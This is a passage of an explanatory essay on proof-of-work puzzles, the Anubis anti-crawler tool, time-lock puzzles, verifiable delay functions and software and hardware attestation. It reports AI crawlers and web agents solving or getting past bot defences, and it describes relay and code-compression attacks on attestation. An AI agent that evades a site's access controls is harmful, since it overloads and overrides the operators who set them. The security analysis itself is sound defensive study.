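Engineers are still interested in client puzzles. *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues, 2024), which Juels co-authored, proposed adding them to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. For this use, it doesn't matter whether the client is a person or a program, because the server only needs each request to take enough computation that nobody can easily flood it.

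### Who can afford the price

For email, a proof-of-work puzzle has to be hard enough to deter spammers but easy enough for everyone else. The security researchers Laurie and Clayton (2004) investigated whether any level of difficulty could do both. They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers solved the puzzles on hijacked computers, and got similar answers. They then checked records from a large internet provider and found that, at that difficulty, a significant number of legitimate senders could not have kept up their usual volume of mail.

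Suppose each message takes five minutes of computation, so that one computer can send at most 288 a day. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked machines could still send almost 2.9 million a day, while a sports club with one computer would need almost two days to send its newsletter to 500 members. Making the puzzle ten times harder would still let the spammer send 288,000 messages a day, but would limit anyone with one computer to about 29.

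But a mail server need not demand the same amount of computation from every sender. It could require none from known correspondents, a little from senders with a good record and several minutes from strangers. A system called CAMRAM, for example, required work only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, acknowledged that such arrangements might change the calculations, though they also add a lot of complexity, and narrowed the claim to say that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Back was already using Hashcash more modestly, to help messages past spam filters that might otherwise have blocked them by mistake. Mail without a solved puzzle could still get through.

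Varying the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's reputation does solve the sports club's problem. However, telling spammers from legitimate senders then depends mostly on the reputation system, and the puzzle only imposes work on senders the system knows little about. Varying the difficulty also helps a spammer who has taken over a respectable person's computer, because the spammer gets the benefit of the owner's good reputation.

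### Making memory the bottleneck

Another way to make proof of work fairer is to reduce the advantage of fast hardware. Processors differ much more in speed than in how long they wait for data from main memory. Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg therefore designed a puzzle in 2003 that forces the solver to keep fetching data from unpredictable places in a large table. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* reports that a 233 MHz set-top box was only about four times slower at this puzzle than a 3.06 GHz workstation, although the workstation's clock ran 13 times as fast.

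More recent memory-hard functions, such as Argon2id, make every attempt fill a large block of memory. A graphics card gets its speed from thousands of small processors working at once. If each attempt needs 64 megabytes, a card with 24 gigabytes can run fewer than 400 attempts at a time, which leaves most of those processors idle.

This narrows the gap between one machine and another, but a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers also has the memory of all 10,000. Cheap phones, which have the least memory, may still be at the greatest disadvantage. Checking also takes more work, because a server has to fill the same block of memory to verify an Argon2id solution. An attacker can exploit this by sending false solutions. The 2003 design let the recipient check the work without any memory accesses.

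### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof of work never caught on for email. It returned in 2025, this time for web browsing, when companies gathering text for AI models began to overwhelm small websites with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. According to Wikipedia's *Anubis (software)*, the developer Xe Iaso created the proof-of-work tool Anubis after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's server and ignored the file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

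Anubis, a program that stands between a website and its visitors, sends the visitor's browser a challenge. A program on the page tries one number after another until the hash of the challenge and the number begins with enough zeros. Anubis checks the answer with one hash and gives the browser a cookie that, by default, lets it back in for a week without another puzzle. The difficulty setting is the number of leading zeros required in hexadecimal notation, where each digit represents four bits. At the standard difficulty of 4, the hash must therefore begin with 16 zero bits, and each step up multiplies the average work by 16.

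Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice visitors see while they wait, makes the same economic argument as Dwork and Naor. The load is negligible for one person but is supposed to add up for a company scraping at scale. The notice also calls the puzzle a "placeholder" that gives the developers time to work on recognising automated browsers by technical details, such as how they draw fonts.

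The security researcher Ormandy, in *Anubis*, tested the economic argument in August 2025. He assumed that one website had installed Anubis for each of the 11,508 stars, or endorsements, that the project had on the code-sharing site GitHub. A crawler that kept its cookies would need one solution per site per week. He measured about 2^21 hashes a second on a virtual machine that Google offers free, so the weekly bill was

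11,508 × 2^16 / 2^21 ≈ 360 seconds

or six minutes of free computer time to crawl every site for a week.

This is the best case for the crawler, since many crawlers keep changing their internet address and may have to solve a new puzzle for each one. Figures from git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code, allow a less favourable estimate. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation, who helps run the site and posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, reports that a scraper's address makes three or four requests on average and then never reappears. About 2 million requests a day get past the site's puzzle. If nearly all of them came from crawlers and every new address had to solve a puzzle of difficulty 5, the crawlers would need some 570,000 solutions a day. At Ormandy's rate each solution takes half a second, so the work would keep between three and four processors busy all day. That might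 cost a few dollars a day at ordinary cloud prices, and specialised code would reduce it to pennies.

The site itself uses more processor time than that to serve the same requests. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores are constantly preparing pages for scrapers. The crawlers could copy the whole main repository using about 200 seconds of the server's processor time, whereas fetching the same history page by page takes 280 hours. Half a second of hashing is unlikely to deter operators who ignore a saving that large.

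The original argument is also weaker for crawling than for spam. Nearly all spam messages earn nothing, so requiring even a little computation for each one can wipe out the profit. A crawler gets a page of text each time it does the computation, so crawling stays worthwhile as long as the page is worth the computation.

In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) calls the puzzle a regressive tax because a crawler can use one solution for many pages, while people cannot share solutions and each has to wait on a fresh visit. People with slow phones wait longest, and those whose browsers don't run the necessary code are shut out.

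### What operators measured

Anubis stopped a lot of traffic at first. Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026) reports that only about 3.2% of requests to the code server of GNOME, a desktop project for Linux, passed the puzzle. But a 16-bit puzzle takes so little computation that its difficulty can't explain most of these failures. Simple scrapers download a page without running the programs on it, so they would fail however easy the puzzle was.

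Crawlers that do run the program get in. Pinggy reports that by August 2025 the non-profit code host Codeberg had found scrapers solving its challenges. A year later, Ryabitsev-Prime had evidence of crawlers solving difficulty 5 on kernel.org, and added that at difficulty 6 the site was usable "only to extremely patient people". The table above supports this, since difficulty 6 is a 24-bit puzzle.

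Ryabitsev's fullest figures date from late August 2026. According to Pinggy, the site received around 6 million requests a day. About 66% stopped at the puzzle, about 33% got through by solving it, and he estimated that people made roughly 2% of the total. Even if all the requests from people got through, they made up only about one in sixteen of those that did. The share that Anubis stops also varies. In another post that month, Ryabitsev-Prime put it at about 45%, with some additional filtering.

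Turning away between half and two-thirds of the load still helps a site that would otherwise need more servers, and Anubis remains in wide use among open-source projects, including FFmpeg and Wine. Its developers have been moving away from requiring the same amount of computation from every client. Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* describes default rules that give a mildly suspicious client a challenge with no hashing and a moderately suspicious one a puzzle of difficulty 2. That puzzle takes 256 attempts on average, or under 3 milliseconds even on the slow phone, so it mainly tests whether the client runs the program.

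In September 2026, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would offer an Argon2id puzzle for harder cases, partly to defeat solvers that run on graphics cards. The puzzle relies on WebAssembly, which lets browsers run code at close to full speed. Iaso says in *I hate compilers* that people who switch WebAssembly off for security will get a slower version so that Anubis doesn't lock them out. This means that people with unusual browsers will again wait longest.

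Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that Kernel.org may instead restrict the most resource-intensive operations for anonymous visitors and offer fewer pages for crawlers to find. This would reduce the damage without requiring the site to work out who is visiting.

### Whose work was it?

A valid solution to a fresh puzzle is evidence that somebody did the work of solving it after the server issued the challenge. This takes about 2^k attempts on average, though a lucky solver can finish on the first. The solution is only a number, and it is equally valid whether it came from a person's browser, a script or an AI agent.

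In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested this with six AI web agents. They built nine websites with different defences, one of which used Anubis alone, and told the agents to visit them and fill in a form. Some of the agents got past every defence. The researchers could still tell all six apart from people, but only by examining details of the agents' network connections and browsers.

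A solution might be more informative if the task required a different kind of computation. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), for instance, proposes language tasks that require a web agent to use inference, the computation a language model does to produce an answer.

A solution also doesn't show that the client did the work. Ryabitsev thinks the crawlers that reach kernel.org through household devices, such as televisions, may send their puzzles to a central server farm. This is a relay attack, and a deadline does little to stop it because forwarding a puzzle takes a fraction of a second, and a fast server saves more time than that on any puzzle that takes a phone ten seconds.

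A strict deadline could at least show how much computing power was used to produce an answer. A client that solved a 40-bit puzzle within a second would almost certainly have used equipment capable of billions of attempts a second, far more than a phone's browser can make. But anyone could have rented that equipment, a few dozen graphics cards, for an afternoon.

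## What do time-lock puzzles and delay functions show?

Renting a few dozen graphics cards would do little to speed up solving a time-lock puzzle, because each step needs the result of the one before. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) compare solving one to having a baby, which two women cannot do in four and a half months.

They wanted a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time. A bidder could seal a bid until an auction had closed, or a diarist could lock up a diary for fifty years. They rejected the obvious method, which is to use a key so short that a computer would find it by trial and error in about the right time. As with a hash puzzle, people could split the search among many computers or get lucky and find the key early.

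### Squaring again and again

Their puzzle consists of a number of steps, t, and a large number, N, which the setter makes by multiplying two secret primes. In its simplest form, the solver has to find

2^(2^t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The solver starts with 2, squares it, takes the remainder, squares that, and carries on until it has done t squarings. Nobody can begin the fifth squaring without the result of the fourth.

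With N = 77 and t = 10, the results run

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

so the answer is 16. The setter, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can get there faster. When the powers of 2 are divided by 77, the remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 60 matters. The exponent here is 2^10 = 1024, which leaves 4, and 2^4 = 16.

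The shortcut saves little work in this example but far more in a real puzzle. If N has 2,048 binary digits and t is 80 trillion, the setter needs about 46 squarings to reduce the exponent and roughly 2,000 more to finish, while the solver needs all 80 trillion.

A solver could also take a shortcut in the small puzzle by factoring 77, or by noticing that the results repeat every four squarings. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the cycle is almost certain to be far too long to find, and factoring N by the methods known in 1996 would take much longer than doing the squarings. Finding the equivalent of 60 some other way is provably as hard as factoring N.

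To lock a message, the setter encrypts it with an ordinary strong key, adds the puzzle's answer to the key, publishes the sum and destroys the primes. Anyone who completes the squarings can subtract the answer from the sum to recover the key.

Solving the puzzle doesn't depend on luck, because every solver has to do exactly t squarings. But the delay begins only when somebody starts computing. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for the first five years, it will open after about fifteen. Solving it also occupies a computer for the full ten years. Rivest and colleagues therefore thought the method best suited to waits of less than a month. For a precise release date, they recommended trusted agents who would publish keys on schedule.

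### A 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In April 1999 Rivest set a much longer puzzle, called LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The laboratory filled a time capsule that was to stay shut until somebody solved the puzzle. Rivest wanted that to take another 35 years.

Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings. He estimated that a computer of the day running a Java program could do 3,000 a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012, a 13-fold gain, and then 7.5% faster each year, for another 5-fold gain. This gave him a total of about 80 trillion squarings. On hardware that never improved, these would have taken about 850 years, so the 35-year target depended almost entirely on the forecast.

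Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. His computer had been working on it for three years and three months, according to *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019). It was a home PC with what Hackaday's *MIT cryptographers are no match for a determined Belgian* (2019) calls a run-of-the-mill Intel i7 processor. He used only one of the processor's cores and a free arithmetic library (ScienceBlogs, 2019).

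A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May. Its members came from two technology companies, a Turkish university and the foundation behind the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, and needed only two months.

| Computer | Squarings a second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
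| Rivest's forecast for 2034 | 195,000 | 13 years |
| Fabrot's PC, one core | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months |

The last two speeds are averages calculated from the total times. Fabrot's PC was about four times as fast as Rivest had expected computers to be in 2034. Some of that gap probably existed from the start, because Rivest had timed a Java program, while Fabrot used a library written for fast arithmetic on long numbers.

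The FPGA's 20-fold advantage over the PC, which would cut a one-year wait to about 18 days, is a bigger problem for the original argument. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that some work within each squaring could be done in parallel, because multiplying two long numbers involves many small multiplications. But they expected consumer hardware to be within "a small constant factor" of what an intelligence agency had.

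Neither solver found a way to skip any squarings. Rivest misjudged how many years the squarings would take. MIT has since set a replacement puzzle, and MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives its expected lifetime as at least 15 years.

### Checking an answer without knowing the factors

Fabrot's answer was easy to recognise because it unlocked a message beginning "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!". If a puzzle contains no message, the setter can still use the primes to check an answer, but anyone else would have to repeat the squarings.

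Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch addressed this in their 2018 paper *Verifiable Delay Functions*. A verifiable delay function takes an input x and produces an output y, together with a short proof that y is correct. It must meet three conditions:

- Computing y takes about t steps in sequence, even for someone with a huge number of processors who has had time to study the function before seeing x.
- Anyone can check the proof in far fewer steps. Doubling t should add only a little to the work of checking.
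- Each input has only one output that a cheat could feasibly get a verifier to accept.

Hashing a number, then hashing each result in turn, also forces the solver to work in sequence, but it fails the second condition because a checker has to repeat every hash. If the solver publishes intermediate results, many processors can each check a different stretch at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the total work.

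One use of delay functions is drawing random numbers in public. Suppose a lottery derives its winning number from numbers that the players submit between 11:55 and noon. If the organiser simply adds them up, the last player can see the other numbers and choose one that makes her win. If the total goes through a delay function, she would have to finish the calculation before noon to know what to submit. The calculation has to take more than five minutes on the fastest machine that any player might own. If that machine is 20 times as fast as the organiser's ordinary PC, the organiser will need more than an hour and 40 minutes to get the result. Only one computer has to do the calculation, and it can be anyone's.

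### How a short proof can cover trillions of steps

Repeated squaring became the basis of the best-known delay functions after Benjamin Wesolowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak separately found ways to prove the result. In Wesolowski's method, the prover first sends y, the claimed result of squaring x t times. The verifier then chooses a random prime, ℓ. The prover divides 2^t by ℓ to get a quotient Q and a remainder r, and sends

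π = x^Q mod N

The verifier calculates r for itself and accepts if π^ℓ × x^r leaves the same remainder as y when divided by N. An honest proof passes because ℓ × Q + r = 2^t, so the two powers multiply to give x^(2^t).

In the earlier example, x = 2, t = 10, N = 77 and y = 16. Suppose the verifier picks ℓ = 7. Then 2^10 = 1024 = 7 × 146 + 2, so Q = 146 and r = 2, and the prover sends 2^146 mod 77, which is 53. The verifier computes 53^7 mod 77 = 4 and 2^2 = 4, then multiplies them to get 16, which matches y. For 80 trillion squarings, the verifier would need only several hundred multiplications.

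The prover must commit to y before it learns ℓ, because otherwise it could choose any π and compute a false y to match. After committing to a false y, it would have to find an ℓ-th root modulo N for a prime ℓ it could not predict, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the factors of N. In practice, the prover usually derives ℓ from a hash of x and y, so the verifier need not be online.

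Pietrzak's method repeatedly halves the number of squarings to check. The prover sends the value it reached halfway, which splits one claim about t squarings into two claims about t/2. The verifier combines these into a single claim using a random number, and they repeat this until one squaring remains. For 80 trillion squarings that takes about 46 rounds. The proof contains one number per round, compared with one in total for Wesolowski's, but its security relies on a weaker assumption.

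Both methods need an N whose factors nobody knows, because anyone who knows them can take the setter's shortcut. Several organisations can generate N jointly, so that the factors stay secret unless all the organisations collude. Designers can also replace arithmetic modulo N with a class group, a mathematical structure that involves no secret factors.

### The sequentiality assumption

All of this depends on the sequentiality assumption. For repeated squaring, the assumption is that nobody without the factors of N can compute x^(2^t) mod N much faster than by doing t squarings in a row, however many processors they have. Nobody has proved this, and Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to do much of the work in parallel.

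The evidence is somewhat better now. In 2020, Rotem and Segev proved that any method that takes fewer than t steps using only the basic arithmetic operations modulo N would also provide a way to factor N. A method that uses the binary digits of the numbers directly might take fewer steps without providing a way to factor N, but nobody has published one.

Researchers have found faster ways to compute some other delay functions. MinRoot, which researchers connected with Ethereum proposed in 2022, repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a prime. Taking a root requires a few hundred multiplications, apparently in sequence, while checking one takes only three. But Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024) that a solver with enough processors can find each root sooner. The attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of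 the roots. Someone who has tabulated the roots of 2 and 3, for example, can get the root of 12 by multiplying. The processors search in parallel for a way to write the number whose root is needed in terms of small primes whose roots are in the table. The paper also showed weaknesses in two related candidates, Sloth++ and VeeDo, but not in repeated squaring modulo a number with unknown factors.

Factoring is the more immediate risk to repeated squaring. Someone who factored the N in LCS35 could have solved the puzzle with a couple of thousand squarings, which would have taken Fabrot's PC a few thousandths of a second. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, also relies on factoring being hard, so news about RSA's security is relevant to time-lock puzzles too.

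On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from an official US warning that the weaknesses are probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not depend on factoring, and that RSA "might" be fine for now. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he tells people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Prince knows more than Valsorda, but he was giving cautious advice and may not have meant that factoring had become easier.

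Publicly known factoring results are much more modest. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, whereas a 2,048-bit N has 617 digits. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinating a lot of computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. Still, a time-lock puzzle that other people already have can't be changed if a weakness comes to light, unlike a company's encryption, which can be replaced.

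### Faster multiplication

An algorithm that multiplied faster would also shorten the wait, though it would do so by speeding up each squaring and not by removing any. OpenAI published one in October 2026, among the 372 results that Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. For numbers n bits long, the best previous method needed a number of steps that grew in proportion to n log n, and mathematicians widely believed that nobody could do better. The new one grows in proportion to

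n × (log n)^(1−ε), where ε = 2^(−182)

Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this an enormous improvement despite the tiny exponent. He helped devise the previous record-holder and points out that earlier advances gained even less as n grew. But this comparison is about what happens as n grows without limit. For a 2,048-bit number, the factor (log n)^ε differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^54.

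Such formulas also leave out constant factors, which can easily outweigh the gain. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its constants are too large for it to be useful at any practical size. Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, which would include faster repeated squaring.

OpenAI has already gone further with the Fourier transform, the main calculation in fast multiplication. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that the number of basic operations the transform needs grows roughly as n times the square root of log n. This is a much bigger theoretical gain, but it also describes growth with size, and does not by itself show that anyone can square a 2,048-bit number faster.

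### Somebody waited

If a verifier sends out a fresh puzzle of t squarings and receives the correct answer, and the sequentiality assumption holds, then at least t / S seconds have passed, where S is the number of squarings a second that the fastest machine in the world can do. The verifier doesn't know S. Cryptophage's 15 million squarings a second is a lower limit on S from 2019, and anyone with a faster machine has no reason to announce it.

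As with a hash puzzle, the answer doesn't show who did the work. Fabrot got the same number after 39 months of computing that Cryptophage got after two months. Someone posing as the airline's booking agent could forward the travel firm's puzzle to a rented FPGA and return the result.

The wait also doesn't limit how many identities one operator can maintain. Extra processors can't shorten a single puzzle, but they can solve separate puzzles in parallel. An operator with a thousand processor cores could solve one-minute puzzles for a thousand invented agents in the same minute.

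## Can response time show what code a machine is running?

In software-based attestation, a machine runs a calculation on the contents of its own memory, unlike a time-lock puzzle, which has the same answer whichever machine solves it. If someone has altered the code in that memory, the machine should need extra steps to produce the right answer, so the verifier checks for a delay.

### A checksum over the device's own memory

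The method began with small devices, such as sensors, that have no security hardware. Suppose an administrator wants to know whether a sensor still runs the software she installed. She could request a hash of its memory, but malicious code could keep a copy of the original software in spare memory and hash that instead.

SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published in 2004, adds a time bound. The verifier sends the device a random seed, which determines the order in which the device reads its memory, so nobody can predict that order in advance. The device mixes each value it reads into a running total called a checksum. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy of the correct memory contents and compares the results.

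Suppose the device has 16,000 bytes of memory and malicious code has replaced 100 of them. On average, only one read in 160 touches an altered byte, but the order of reads is unpredictable, so the malicious code has to check the address of every read. When the byte at that address has been altered, the code fetches the original value from a hidden copy. The check adds an instruction or two to every read, so the total delay grows with the number of reads, and the verifier can demand enough reads to make the delay noticeable.

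Random reads can miss a location. With N locations and m reads, the chance that a run never touches a particular location is

(1 − 1/N)^m

With ten reads per location, or 160,000 in this example, the chance of missing a given location is about 1 in 22,000. SWATT covers the device's whole memory this way. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes prohibitively long on computers with large memories.

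### Pioneer's half-millisecond margin

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to check a program on an ordinary PC without reading all the PC's memory. The timed checksum covers only a small program, which includes the code that calculates the checksum. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the verifier concludes that the small program is unaltered and in control of the processor. The small program then hashes the larger program that the verifier wants to run, returns the hash and starts the larger program. This second step needs no deadline, because the verifier already trusts the code that carries it out.

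Timing a checksum of the larger program directly would be less safe, because programs often contain long stretches of zeros. An attacker who knew where they were could skip reading them and use the saved time for tampering.

The cheapest attack the researchers identified was to run an altered checksum program while reading from a clean copy stored elsewhere. On their test machine, which had a 2.8 GHz Intel processor, this cost only 0.6 of a clock cycle each time the program went round its loop, or about a fifth of a nanosecond. They allowed for an attacker who could save up to 0.25 milliseconds by eliminating the network delay and another 0.0016 by loading the code into fast memory beforehand. The number of loops, n, then has to satisfy

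n > c × a / o

where c is the clock speed, a is the time the attacker can save and o is the cost of tampering in cycles per loop. This works out at about 1.2 million loops. The researchers used 2.5 million to leave room for variations in the network.

An honest run then took roughly 49 milliseconds, and tampering added about half a millisecond. The time bound was the expected run time plus 0.25 milliseconds for the network. The researchers tested honest and altered code for two hours at each of two places on their local network. The altered code always exceeded the time bound, even when the researchers left out the network delay. At one place, 5 of 60 honest answers were also late. The researchers suggest measuring the network delay just before each challenge to avoid these false rejections.

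The fastest tampered run was thus only about 1% slower than an untampered one, so T_fail was not "far above" T_pass. Pioneer can work with such a small margin because a processor takes almost exactly the same time whenever it runs the same instructions. The researchers used Pioneer to build a detector for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. The detector found every publicly known rootkit for the Linux series they tested.

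### What the verifier has to assume

With a 1% margin, the verifier has to know the hardware exactly, including the processor model, its clock speed and how long its memory takes to respond. If the owner had secretly installed a processor that was 2% faster, altered code could meet the deadline. Pioneer therefore assumes that the attacker controls all the software on the machine but has not changed the hardware.

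The checksum routine also has to be as fast as possible, since an attacker who found a quicker version could use the saved time to hide the tampering. Seshadri and colleagues built theirs from simple operations that are hard to speed up, but acknowledged that proving it optimal was an open problem. In their tests, they found places where adding a do-nothing instruction didn't slow the program, and an attacker might find a more useful instruction to put there.

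In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009), Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues challenged these arguments with working attacks on commodity sensors. One general attack assembled malicious behaviour from fragments of the device's legitimate code. Another compressed the legitimate code to make room for malicious code, which undermines schemes that rely on the device having no free space. The researchers also attacked SWATT and a related family of schemes called ICE, and argued that both would be difficult to fix.

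Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, disputed some of these findings in a published refutation. Such disputes are hard to settle because T_fail is usually an estimate based on the best known attack. Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo later designed checksums with a proof of optimality. But as Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) note in a preprint on SAGE, the proof applies to a simplified model of a computer in which every instruction takes the same time.

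*SEDA: Scalable Embedded Device Attestation*, which presents a later scheme for checking large groups of devices, says that the assumptions behind timing-based checks are "hard to achieve in practice" and limit such checks to devices that the verifier can reach directly. Some researchers have continued to work on the approach, including Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, who adapted it in *RealSWATT* to embedded devices, such as those in factories, that have to complete their main tasks on time.

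### A faster machine nearby

The hardest assumption to guarantee over a network is that the device gets no outside help. The right checksum depends only on the seed and the correct code, and neither is secret, so an infected computer could relay the seed to a clean machine and send back that machine's answer.

As with hash puzzles, a fast helper can save more time than forwarding takes. With Pioneer's figures, a helper 2% faster would save about 1 millisecond on the checksum, while the round trip to it across the local network would take at most a quarter of a millisecond. A helper twice as fast would finish in under 25 milliseconds, and the infected computer could wait to answer until the usual 49 milliseconds had passed.

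A longer checksum doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the verifier connects over the internet and has to allow for 50 milliseconds of network variation. By Pioneer's formula, the checksum needs more than 230 million loops, which would take the honest machine about 4.6 seconds. The verifier could detect tampering again, but the 2% faster helper would now save 90 milliseconds.

Pioneer excludes helpers by controlling the network. The verifier can connect to the machine by a single cable, or an administrator can set the network switches so that the machine can reach only the verifier during the test. A company can do this with its own office computers, but the travel firm can't do it with a stranger's server.

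### SAGE and the graphics card

SAGE, from ETH Zurich and KAUST in Saudi Arabia, uses timed checksums to check code on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that runs AI models. The verifier runs on the same machine's main processor to avoid network delays, and its messages take about 500 nanoseconds to reach the GPU. It sits inside an SGX enclave, a protected region of Intel processors that even the operating system should not be able to read. A remote customer first checks the enclave using the hardware attestation described below.

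A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so an attacker could use any part of it that the checksum left idle. SAGE's checksum fills all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and uses every available register, the chip's fastest storage. Reading a value from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the program fills the wait with arithmetic that also feeds into the checksum. Nvidia publishes little about its low-level instructions, so the researchers had to decode the format and write their own tool to generate them. The resulting checksum ran about 230% faster than a version they produced with Nvidia's assembler.

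In the 2022 preprint, the unaltered checksum took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The researchers set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds. An unaltered run misses this deadline about once in 200 times, and the verifier then repeats the test. The researchers simulated an attack by adding one do-nothing instruction to a 428-instruction loop, which raised the average to 497.7 milliseconds. This single extra instruction was detectable, but the fastest altered run they report took 496.6 milliseconds, missing the deadline by only 0.2.

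That test left out one of SAGE's main defences. In the full design, the program keeps rewriting some of its own instructions according to the current checksum. This is meant to stop an attacker from running altered code while reading a clean copy, as in the attack on Pioneer. With this feature on, the GPU spent so long waiting for new instructions that it reached only 75% of its peak performance, leaving idle capacity that an attacker could use. Adding an inner loop brought it back to 100%, but the verifier has to calculate the same checksum on an ordinary processor, which took between 8 and 39 minutes, depending on the machine. The researchers consider this too long to be practical, but they think Nvidia could fix the problem, perhaps by adding one instruction to its chips.

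SAGE also doesn't fully deal with faster helpers. If the machine contains several GPUs, the verifier takes control of the most powerful one first. Ivanov and colleagues propose detecting help from a GPU in another machine by making the test so short that the network delay exceeds the time the faster GPU saves. The half-second checksum in their experiments is much too long for this. A GPU 10% faster would save about 45 milliseconds, while round trips on Pioneer's local network took less than a quarter of a millisecond.

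The verifier also has to trust the machine's hardware and firmware and know its exact configuration. The preprint by Ivanov and colleagues allowed for an attacker with physical access to the machine but not to the inside of its chips. Their 2023 version narrowed this to a remote attacker who can change any software but no hardware. They say this is realistic when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine, but the method doesn't help a customer who suspects the provider.

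The 2023 paper presents SAGE as a second line of defence and argues that the combination stays secure as long as either the hardware or the software method does. This seems too optimistic for a remote customer, because SAGE's verifier runs inside an SGX enclave, and an attacker who breaks the enclave controls the clock.

### Signatures from inside the chip

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key instead of a deadline. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that each H100 GPU has a unique private key burned into it during manufacture, and that Nvidia certifies the matching public key. Intel and AMD build similar keys into their server processors.

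*SinClave* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Before a program starts in the protected environment, a trusted part of the system measures it, essentially by hashing its code. A certified key then signs the measurement so the verifier can tell it came from a genuine chip. The verifier compares the measurement with the one it expects. It can also require the signed message to include a fresh random number that it supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. A faster helper has no advantage because the check doesn't depend on response time.

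*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system for cloud servers, warns that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". A program with a security hole gets the same valid signature every time, and an attacker may use the hole to take over the program after it has started. With timed checksums, a verifier can demand a new checksum at any time, which Seshadri and colleagues considered an advantage.

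The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the technical design would not stop a chip maker and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine.

### A genuine signature from the wrong machine

A signed measurement shows that a genuine chip has loaded the expected program, but not that the chip is in the machine the verifier meant to check. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) analyses what an attacker can do with this gap in Intel's SGX.

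Suppose a hospital wants to send a decryption key to a protected program on a cloud server. Malware on the server forwards the attestation request to a computer in the attacker's workshop, which loads the same program in a genuine enclave. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the hospital sends the key. The enclave still protects the key, but the attacker now has physical access to the hardware and can take as long as necessary to attack it.

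ProximiTEE adds a small trusted device, attached to the server, that runs a distance-bounding check on the enclave. If the malware relays the check over a network to another enclave, the answer arrives too late. The enclave has very little to calculate, which avoids Pioneer's problem with helpers. However, the hospital must trust whoever attached the device.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays without a clock. Two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key from its hardware. One encrypts the verifier's random number, and the other has to decrypt it. If an attacker forwards the request to another machine, the two programs derive different keys and the decryption fails.

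These methods help when the owner of the intended machine is honest and malware is diverting the request. An impostor who supplies the machine has less need to divert requests. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who takes a genuine attestation report from a machine at hand and presents it with a respectable organisation's published certificates. The verifier then concludes that the organisation runs the attacker's machine, unless something ties the report to the organisation's own hardware.

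### When the signing key gets out

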